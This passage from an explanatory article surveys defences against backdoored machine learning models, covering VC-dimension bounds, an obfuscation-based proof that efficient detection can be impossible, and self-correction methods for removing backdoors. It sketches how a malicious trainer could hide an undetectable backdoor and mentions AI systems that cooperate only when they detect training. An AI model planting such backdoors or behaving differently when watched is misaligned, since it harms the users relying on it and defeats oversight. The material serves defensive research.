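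Picking the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed the honest model breaks this symmetry, but it also limits what the result covers. The profile-cleaning service does not fit the game, because the company decides in advance which changes will lead to approval. The game is closer to a case in which a customer the company did not choose asks for a favour, and the company then alters the model to approve that customer's application.

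Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. In that case, nothing would make the trigger random.

### Capacity sets the limit

With unlimited computing power, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

1 − c·V·ε,

where V is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the largest share of inputs the attacker may change. The theorem fixes c only to within a constant factor. When the formula gives less than one half, the defender can do no better than guess.

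The defender predicts what a model without the backdoor would output on the suspicious input. It draws a sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the model it received and trains a new model on them. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, and raises the alarm if most of the new models' outputs on the suspicious input differ from the original model's. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which the backdoor changes the output. If the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most about a 20% chance of containing any.

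The proof shows that the defender loses with probability at most about 15Vε. If the VC dimension V is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), this bound is 1.5%. Rarer backdoors are easier to defend against in this setting, even though they are harder to find by random testing. This is because the defender already has the suspicious input, and a model that differs from a simple one on only a few inputs is unusual in its class.

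The formula also shows why no method can protect a class with too much capacity. The attacker can take V inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them the only ordinary inputs and choose their honest labels at random. The attacker then flips the label of one of them, the trigger. The defender cannot infer the trigger's correct label from the other labels, and the attacker has changed only one label in V.

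The guarantee is too weak to be useful for very large models. For common kinds of neural network, the VC dimension is at least roughly proportional to the number of weights. With a VC dimension of 10 billion, the proof would give 99% confidence only against backdoors that change the model's output on less than about one input in 15 trillion. In the worst case, an attacker allowed to change the output on one input in a billion could reduce the defender to guessing. Real data may be much easier to defend than the worst case, but the theorem does not show how much protection the defender would then have.

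### When defence takes too much computation

The general method also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues asked what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn every model in a class from examples, the defender can use it instead of the slow method to defend that class efficiently, as long as the changed share is small enough.

Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, each further question halves the share of inputs that follow the same path, so a backdoor that changes very few inputs must involve a very long path. The defender only has to count the questions on the suspicious input's path. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of following a path of 30 or more questions.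 This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but it only covers the case where all inputs are equally likely.

Efficient defence is impossible when the class of models is rich enough to include obfuscated programs. Christiano and colleagues prove this for logical circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's honest model is a program that uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks random. To make the backdoored model, the attacker removes just enough information from the key that it no longer reveals the correct answer to the trigger, hard-codes the wrong answer, and then obfuscates the program.

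The defender can run this program on every other input and still learn nothing useful about the correct output on the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily because the program has changed on only one input, but an efficient defender has at most a negligible advantage over guessing. Large neural networks can simulate circuits, so no efficient method can defend all of them either.

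Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though it may produce networks that are hard to interpret without anyone intending it. A malicious trainer could build the construction on purpose. They also point out that a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger, so knowing how someone made a model can make an otherwise infeasible detection task easy.

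### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues try to get a trustworthy answer from a suspect model without deciding whether it has a backdoor. They start from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits of each result, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random.

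To add 40 and 25, the user does not ask for the sum directly, because that may be one of the inputs the program gets wrong. Instead, the user picks a random number, say 71, and makes three calls:

1. 40 + 71, which gives 11.
2. 25 − 71, which gives 54.
3. 11 + 54, which gives 65.

The random number cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls are. Each call has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%. Because this is below one half, the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common answer. About 540 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong final answer to around 1%, and about 1,000 reduce it to less than 0.1%.

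Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning models. An attacker would not place the errors at random, so each query, taken alone, has to look like an ordinary random input. An accurate model is correct on most such inputs, wherever the attacker has hidden the backdoor. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only on inputs close to the suspicious one.

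### Which tasks it works for

Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, such as a credit limit that rises by a fixed amount for each extra unit of income. To check the output for a given input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the suspect model on both, and extrapolates from the results. If the model gives 50 at a distance of 10 from the original input and 54 at a distance of 12, the output rises by 2 per unit, so the output for the original input should be 30. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median.

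Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the second answer were 54.1 instead of 54, the result would be 29.5, so an error of 0.1 would become one of 0.5. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows, because random points in a space with many dimensions are nearly always far away. With 100 input numbers, the basic method guarantees a credit limit within 100 dollars of the reference value only if the suspect model is usually within 5 cents. An improved version magnifies errors less, but it needs some examples that are correctly labelled apart from non-malicious errors.

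For a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points on each line, and the errors can grow much faster. The number of queries does not depend on how many numbers the input contains, and neither the basic linear method nor the polynomial one needs labelled examples.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cover some yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no inputs. Any such decision rule is a weighted sum of patterns, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". The method works if every pattern in the true rule has either no weight or a fairly large one, as in shallow decision trees. The defender uses a classic algorithm to find the heavily weighted patterns by querying the suspect model, then measures their weights again on correctly labelled examples that the attacker has not touched. This produces a complete new model that is almost independent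 of the attacker's choices.

This works only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. For inputs made up of 1,024 yes-or-no values and decision trees up to ten questions deep, the theorem applies only if the model is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

These results assume that the true labels are close to one of these simple functions and that inputs are spread evenly over the allowed range. They assume nothing about how the trainer built the model. The model must be highly accurate, which the defender can check with ordinary tests. The attacker may choose any trigger but doesn't control the true labels, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chooses the labels and the trigger is random. The results would therefore cover the company's profile-cleaning service if loan decisions were simple enough.

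Real loan decisions probably aren't that simple, and if they were, the bank might not need the company, because it could learn a linear rule with 100 inputs from only somewhat more than 100 good examples. The method saves more work when learning from examples is hard, as it appears to be for the decision trees above. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the labels follow no pattern, removing a backdoor takes about as many examples and queries as learning the task from scratch.

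### The four methods compared

Only partition-and-vote and randomised smoothing have results on large datasets, and neither protects the bank from the company that trained its model. The two methods designed for a malicious trainer remain theoretical.

| Method | Attacker covered | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | A data supplier who adds or removes a limited number of examples | The user trains every model honestly, and the trigger does not fool clean models | Little or no extra training, but every model must process each input | 1.28 million images with 16 models; 500 fine-tuned language models with 1 billion weights each |
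| Randomised smoothing | Someone who makes a small change to an input | The model is right about most nearby inputs | Many runs for each answer | ImageNet, with honestly trained models |
| Run-time defence game | A trainer whose backdoor must work for a random trigger | The changed share of inputs is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension | Exponential time in general, but one run for decision trees | Theory only |
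| Removal without detection | A trainer who may choose any trigger | The true labels follow a simple rule, inputs are evenly spread and the model is very accurate | Repeated queries for each answer, or one reconstruction of the whole model | Theory only |
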